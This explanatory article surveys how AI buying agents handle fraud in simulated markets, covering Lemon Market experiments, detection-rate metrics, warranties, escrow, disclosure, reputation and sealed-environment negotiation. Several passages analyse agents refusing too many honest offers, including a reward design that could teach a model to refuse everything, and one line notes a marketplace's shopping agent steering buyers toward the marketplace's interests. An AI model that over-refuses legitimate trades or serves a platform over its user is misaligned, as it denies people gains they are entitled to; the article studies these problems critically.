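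Three fraudulent identities took less than 5 percent of all revenue, whichever model was buying. Nine took between 10 and 17 percent and did better against Claude and GPT than against Gemini. Bids fell from about 10 per round to 6.

Karten and colleagues attribute the fall in bids to buyers passing on suspicious listings. The fall alone doesn't show that buyers were too cautious, because fraudulent identities had replaced six of the nine honest sellers, leaving fewer cars worth bidding on. To measure excessive caution, we would need to know how many fairly priced cars from honest sellers the buyers saw and refused.

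Buyers without special instructions didn't systematically use reputation, a useful clue to which sellers were honest. Honest sellers' reputations stayed nearly perfect, while those of the fraudulent seller's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

Karten and colleagues then prompted buyers to weigh each listing's description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases, and to pass if nothing looked like good value. The prompt included typical prices for each level of quality and a warning that some sellers lie. With Gemini buyers and six fraudulent identities, this reduced the fraud's share of revenue by about 30 percent.

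With the prompt, buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even, which was still no better than buying nothing. They made about as many trades as without it, so the improvement came from choosing better cars rather than from buying fewer.

### What a 92 percent detection rate means

Karten and colleagues also trained a buyer based on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters. It played in markets with 11 untrained buyers, and the number of fraudulent identities rose from three to about seven as it improved. Its detection rate rose from 88 percent before training to 92 percent at the end, and stayed above 87 percent throughout. Its purchase rate stayed below 13 percent.

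Those figures could describe a buyer with excellent judgement or one that hardly buys anything. The purchase rate doesn't distinguish the two, because it covers only fraudulent listings and so must be low whenever detection is high. A buyer that refused every car would score 100 percent for detection and zero for fraudulent purchases.

The more useful figure, given in an appendix, is that the buyer bought between 17 and 33 percent of honest listings. These percentages look low because a buyer that sees five listings can buy only one. For the same reason, a buyer that chose a listing at random every round would avoid 80 percent of the fraudulent ones.

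If the reported rates are shares of the listings the buyer saw, and seven of the 12 sellers are fraudulent, five listings include an average of 2.9 fraudulent and 2.1 honest ones. If the buyer then takes 11 percent of the fraudulent listings, its rate at the end of training, and 25 percent of the honest ones, it buys something in about 84 percent of rounds. About 38 percent of its purchases are fraudulent, compared with 58 percent for a buyer choosing at random. If the rates are instead shares of rounds, the buyer buys in 36 percent of rounds, and 31 percent of its purchases are fraudulent. On either reading, it still buys regularly, but its judgement is much worse than a 92 percent detection rate suggests.

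The training reward gave detection a weight of 40 percent, the buyer's financial gain 30 percent and the health of the market 30 percent. A detection rate of 92 percent would contribute 0.37 by itself, yet the total levelled off at about 0.34. If that total is a plain weighted sum, the other two parts together were slightly negative, which suggests that the buyer was still losing money. A buyer that refused everything would have earned the full 0.40 for detection and lost nothing on cars, so a reward of this kind could teach a model to refuse too much, though this buyer doesn't seem to have done so.

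### When frequent refusals do little harm

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that agents are losing good trades. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three players traded colored chips. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other color. Players took turns proposing trades, nine per game, and the other two could accept or refuse each one.

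The study compared 216 people with two language models and Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and revises its estimates after each answer. Every group contained only one kind of player. The table shows the share of the largest possible total gain that each kind of player achieved.

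| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents did best, although their lead over people in the two-color game could be chance. They often refused each other's proposals because the proposals were ambitious. They never refused a profitable offer out of caution, since a Bayesian agent accepts any trade it can make that leaves it better off. In the three-color game, a Bayesian proposer gained an average of $3.17 from each accepted trade, compared with $1.21 for people and $0.44 for GPT-4o. A refusal used up one of the nine turns, but the proposer learned something from it about the others' values.

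Qian and colleagues also looked for decisions that players would have regretted. One player refused an offer of two chips worth 50 cents each for three of their own worth 30 cents each, and never made up the missed 10 cents. Another gained $1.80 by accepting a trade, then lacked the chips for a $2.00 trade on the next turn. GPT-4o often made the second kind of mistake, accepting a trade too early and missing a better one.

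The Bayesian agents' rule of accepting every apparent gain works because the chips have private values. In the Lemon Market, the same rule would lead a buyer to buy whenever the seller lied convincingly. The experiment also doesn't show how Bayesian agents would do against people or language models, because it never put them in the same game. Both language models date from 2024.

### Measuring both errors together

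To find out whether an agent is too trusting or too suspicious, a tester needs to give it both good and bad offers and know the value of each. Suppose the agent would gain 20 dollars from each of 90 honest offers and lose 100 dollars on each of 10 fraudulent ones. The next table compares four hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Frauds refused | Honest offers refused | Lost to fraud | Gains missed | Net result |
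|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| Chooses carefully | 80% | 10% | 200 | 180 | 1,420 |
| Is very suspicious | 90% | 60% | 100 | 1,080 | 620 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |

The careful agent ranks first by money but third by fraud detection, where the agent that refuses everything ranks first. Even the agent that accepts everything does better financially than the very suspicious one. The total dollar cost of an agent's errors is its fraud losses plus its missed gains. Reporting the two amounts separately also shows which kind of error to correct.

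The fairest test compares the agent's decisions with the best possible decisions given the same information. Refusing a sound car is not a mistake if the car looked exactly like the bad ones. Refusals are easier to interpret when prices are fixed and the agent has only one chance to accept, because an agent that can keep bargaining may refuse a good offer to get a better one.

The share of fraudulent offers should vary too. If 80 of the 100 offers were fraudulent, the careful agent would accept 16 frauds and 18 honest offers and lose 1,240 dollars, while the agent that refuses everything would lose nothing. A good agent's suspicion rises and falls with the amount of fraud it meets. Excessive caution is easiest to detect in markets with no fraud, which Karten and colleagues included in their design, because every refusal of a car clearly worth more than its price is then a missed gain.

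## Arrangements that make an offer safe to accept

An agent that can't tell good offers from bad ones may still be able to change the terms. Some terms make the seller pay if the goods turn out to be bad, and others deter sellers of bad goods, so the agent depends less on guessing the quality of the goods from the offer.

### Warranties and liability

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers goods whose quality is hard to prove but whose failure is easy to see, such as cars. If the car breaks down, a full warranty pays the buyer the difference in value between a working car and a broken one. The buyer is equally well off either way, so they don't need to know how likely a breakdown is.

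Suppose a car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer if the gearbox lasts and 4,000 if it fails. With a warranty that pays 6,000 on failure, the buyer can safely pay up to 10,000. A seller whose gearbox has a 10 percent chance of failing expects to pay out 600, and one whose gearbox has a 60 percent chance expects to pay out 3,600.

A seller who asks for 8,500 without a warranty reveals that the car has more than a 25 percent chance of failing. If that chance is f, selling the car for 10,000 with the warranty would bring in an average of 10,000 − 6,000f, which is less than 8,500 only if f is above 25 percent. Such a car is worth less than 8,500 to the buyer. Grossman proves that this holds generally for risk-averse buyers, even if they deal with the seller only once.

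A fee that depends on success has a similar effect. In Grossman's example, a lawyer charges 1,000 dollars for losing a case and 10,000 for winning it. A lawyer who could instead charge a flat 5,000 would prefer these terms only if the chance of winning was above 44 percent.

Full warranties work less well when the buyer can cause the failure, since a fully covered car owner has little reason to change the oil. Grossman was still surprised that full warranties aren't more common. Burglar alarm companies, for example, don't usually insure their customers against theft. An outside insurer that charges the same premium whichever company made the alarm is no substitute, because buyers can't learn anything about the maker from the insurer's terms.

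A warranty is also worthless if the seller won't pay. A fraud who plans to disappear can promise as much as an honest seller unless someone else holds a deposit, as in the market with warrants that Lei and colleagues tested.

The law can also make sellers liable without any bargaining. In the GPT-5.1 expert market, a liability rule led every consumer to take part. It is less clear who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the person who relied on the agent or the firm that built it should be responsible. They note that a 2024 European Union directive extends product liability to software and its updates.

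### A price that depends on the outcome

In the takeover game, the firm is worth v to its owner, anything from 0 to 100, and 1.5v to the buyer. No fixed bid makes money on average. Suppose the buyer instead promises to pay 1.2v once the result of the oil exploration is public. The owner gains 0.2v by selling, so owners accept at every value of v, and the buyer learns nothing about v from their acceptance. The buyer gains 0.3v. Since v averages 50, the owner gains 10 on average and the buyer 15, which together make up all the value a sale can create.

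Tying only part of the price to the firm's value can be enough. Let the price be c + tv, where c is a fixed amount and t is between 0 and 1. An owner accepts if c + tv is at least v, which means that v is at most c/(1 − t). Call this limit x, and suppose it is no more than 100. The firms that sell are worth an average of x/2 to their owners, so the buyer's average result is

1.5(x/2) − c − t(x/2) = x(t/2 − 1/4)

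This is positive when t is above one half. In the next table, the fixed part is just large enough for every owner to accept.

| Share of v in the price (t) | Fixed part (c) | Buyer's average result | Owner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | loses 25 | gains 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | breaks even | gains 25 |
| 0.6 | 40 | gains 5 | gains 20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | gains 15 | gains 10 |

The arrangement depends on both sides being able to observe the value later. After the sale, the buyer runs the firm and may understate what it is worth. Owners who are promised 1.2v will refuse if they expect the buyer to report less than five sixths of the true value, because they would receive less than v. A resale price is harder to dispute, so an agent that buys goods to resell could pay each seller a share of the proceeds, as consignment shops do. The seller then has to wait for the money and bear some of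 the risk.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received and checked the goods. In the earlier marketplace, 98 of 198 offers came from honest sellers and the rest from frauds who would send nothing. With escrow, the agent could accept every offer. It would gain 20 dollars from each honest seller and get its money back whenever the seller was a fraud, for an average gain of 9.90 dollars per offer. The check that was wrong 10 percent of the time was worth only 3.86 dollars. These frauds would also have no reason to keep sending offers, because they gain nothing under escrow.

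Escrow protects the buyer only against problems they can find before the service releases the money, such as an empty box, and not against a phone battery that dies after a month. The service also has to settle disputes, since a dishonest buyer can claim that nothing arrived. The agent, not the counterparty, should choose the service, because a fraudulent counterparty may suggest one it controls.

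### What silence reveals

An honest seller with good evidence can show it. Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If buyers assumed that unlabelled boxes held an average of 50 apples, sellers with more than 50 would label theirs. The average for unlabelled boxes would fall to about 25, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too, and so on until only empty boxes had no label. Buyers should therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

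In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument assumes that proof costs nothing and that the buyer knows the seller has it. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and proving its value costs 10. Sellers of items worth less than 20 do better by staying silent, and their items are worth 10 on average. If proof is free but 10 percent of sellers don't have any, an item whose seller stays silent is worth about 24 on average. If half of sellers have no proof, the average is about 41. An agent that assumes the worst whenever a service history is missing will reject many sound cars whose owners have lost the papers.

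Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose an inspection of a car gave ten scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the seller shows only a 9 and two 8s. The buyer should expect the other seven to average about 4, which puts the car's overall average at about 5.3, compared with 8.3 for the scores shown. An agent that can read the whole report should ask for it.

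Specific questions are the most useful because the seller can prove the answers. In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman argued that no law needs to require disclosure when it costs nothing, but he urged extreme caution in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. He thought broad disclosure laws could backfire, because sellers would protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers couldn't find the important facts. Such laws seem more useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house.

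### Reputation and new identities

A seller may also be honest to protect future profits. The standard model comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Sellers in this model keep quality high because they expect future prices to exceed their costs, according to Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989).

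Suppose a seller makes 10 dollars on each honest sale and would make 60 by sending junk, after which nobody would buy from that seller again. If each honest sale has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, an honest seller earns an average of 100 dollars in total, more than the 60 from cheating. If competition lowers the price by 5 dollars, the honest total falls to 50 while cheating still brings in 55, so the seller cheats. Buyers who always choose the cheapest seller, as the GPT-5.1 consumers tended to do, can therefore make cheating more profitable than honesty.

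Cheap new identities have the same effect. A seller who can return under another name for free makes 60 on every sale. To prevent this, a new identity has to cost at least 50, the extra profit from cheating once. The cost could be a fee, a deposit or a period of low profits while buyers learn to trust the newcomer. In *Agent Bazaar*, new identities started with a good reputation, so the fraudster lost little by replacing an old one. A lower starting reputation would deter fraud better but make it harder for honest newcomers to find buyers.

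Banning accounts doesn't solve the problem because, as Shahidi and colleagues note, a banned person can open new ones. They discuss systems that verify that each account belongs to a different human, including one from the World Foundation that scans people's irises. A platform could then attach a reputation to the person instead of the account. These systems need wide adoption to make much difference, and a verified person can still launch an agent that sends spam.

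An agent's counterpart also needs to know whether the agent has authority to commit its principal, and up to what amount. Otherwise, a principal who regrets a deal could claim that the agent had no right to make it.

Platforms can also charge senders for each offer. Shahidi and colleagues expect online marketplaces to add fees or limits as agents make fake listings cheaper to produce. If one fraudulent message in 50 succeeds and brings in 100 dollars, each message earns 2 dollars on average, so a fee of 3 dollars per message makes the fraud unprofitable. An honest seller who contacts only one buyer would pay 3 dollars.

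### Inspecting information and then forgetting it

It is hard for a seller to let buyers inspect information before they buy it, because a buyer who has read it no longer needs to pay for it, a paradox described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A software agent can avoid this problem because, unlike a person, it can read the information, decide whether to buy it and, if it declines, delete all record of it.

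*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market in which agents with limited budgets bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. Agents could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the system erased whatever they didn't buy. In one test, agents chose among three passages, one of which was known to answer the question. Agents that could read the passages bought the right one and no others more often than agents that saw only titles. The increase was 18 percent with Llama 2, 17 percent with GPT-4 and 5 percent with GPT-3.5.

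Inspection also improved the final answers for the same spending, as judged by GPT-4. Without it, the answers stopped improving after the agent spent about 50 credits. These models are old, and the simulation imposed the forgetting, whereas a real seller would want proof that the buyer's agent hadn't kept a copy.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The environment can also produce an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. The program releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

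Suppose an invention is worth 100 with outside investment and 40 without it. In the model, an inventor who expects the investor to steal the idea reveals nothing and keeps 40. Inside the sealed environment, the two agents can share the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Because the agents may make mistakes, Stephenson and colleagues recommend capping what the investor's agent can spend.

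The hardware isn't perfectly secure. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists attacks that infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret can be before stealing it becomes worthwhile. If a provider who breaks in has a 50 percent chance of being caught and paying 1 million dollars, a single environment can protect a secret worth up to 1 million dollars. The limit rises to 21 million if three providers would have to break in together, because they would share the proceeds and all have to escape detection.

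Models also have to recognize when the protection is real. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to describe an invention to a potential investor. A judge model scored how much each one disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the prompt told the model | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed environment | 0.30 |
| It was in one, with no proof | 0.45 |
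| It was in one, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in one, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim increased disclosure almost as much as a claim with proof, so a dishonest host could gain a lot by lying. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed, but they reacted very differently when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 percent. The attestations were simulated, and a low score could have causes other than distrust. Still, a seller's agent that holds back when disclosure is safe loses much of the technology's benefit.

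Reading a report before buying it shows whether it is relevant, but not whether it is true. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proposes letting a model that inspects a piece of information buy more information before deciding, with another model inspecting the additional information in turn. The paper comes with a working server and suggests using the same method to sell checks on ordinary products.

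### Cheaper checks and their limits

Agents could make many of these arrangements cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents can read every document and review, compare sources and carry out due diligence at almost no extra cost. In the earlier marketplace, a check that isn't worth 20 dollars from a human inspector would be well worth 10 cents from an agent.

This benefit can disappear when messages are easy to send, because even a good check lets through too many frauds once enough fraudulent offers arrive. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where AI-written applications flood employers. They also expect firms to make prices harder to compare and to write product information to influence agents, so they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

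Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a marketplace's own shopping agent may steer customers toward whatever benefits the marketplace, so a buyer shouldn't treat the agent's approval of a listing as an independent check.

### Simpler choices for the model

The form of a transaction can also help an agent avoid mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* compared two auctions with the same best strategy. In a sealed second-price auction, each bidder should bid what the item is worth to them. In a rising-price version, bidders only have to say at each price whether they will stay in, and should leave when the price reaches their value for the item. The table shows the average gap between the bidder's value and their bid or exit price, for items worth up to 49 dollars.

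| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Better explanations also reduced errors in sealed bids. The average size of the error, too high or too low, fell from $3.20 to $1.29 when the prompt explained what happens after winning and after losing. It fell to $1.95 when the prompt stated that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay.

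Prompting models to reason more didn't always lead to better bids. Asking them to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent, but the bids didn't clearly improve. Asking them to think about what their opponents would do increased the average error by $0.76. Developers should therefore judge a prompt by the decisions it produces rather than by the model's explanations.

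These auctions had private values, so they can't show whether a model accounts for what winning or acceptance reveals. Thinking about opponents could be harmful with private values but still necessary in a common-value auction, where rivals' bids contain information about the item. The study also deliberately used models that made many errors, and more capable models already bid close to their private values.

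Prompts have also helped in markets where the buyer has to judge quality, as in *Agent Bazaar*. Rahaman and colleagues had models simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to avoid overspending. When two passages contained the same information at the same price, GPT-3.5 reliably avoided buying both only after such a debate.
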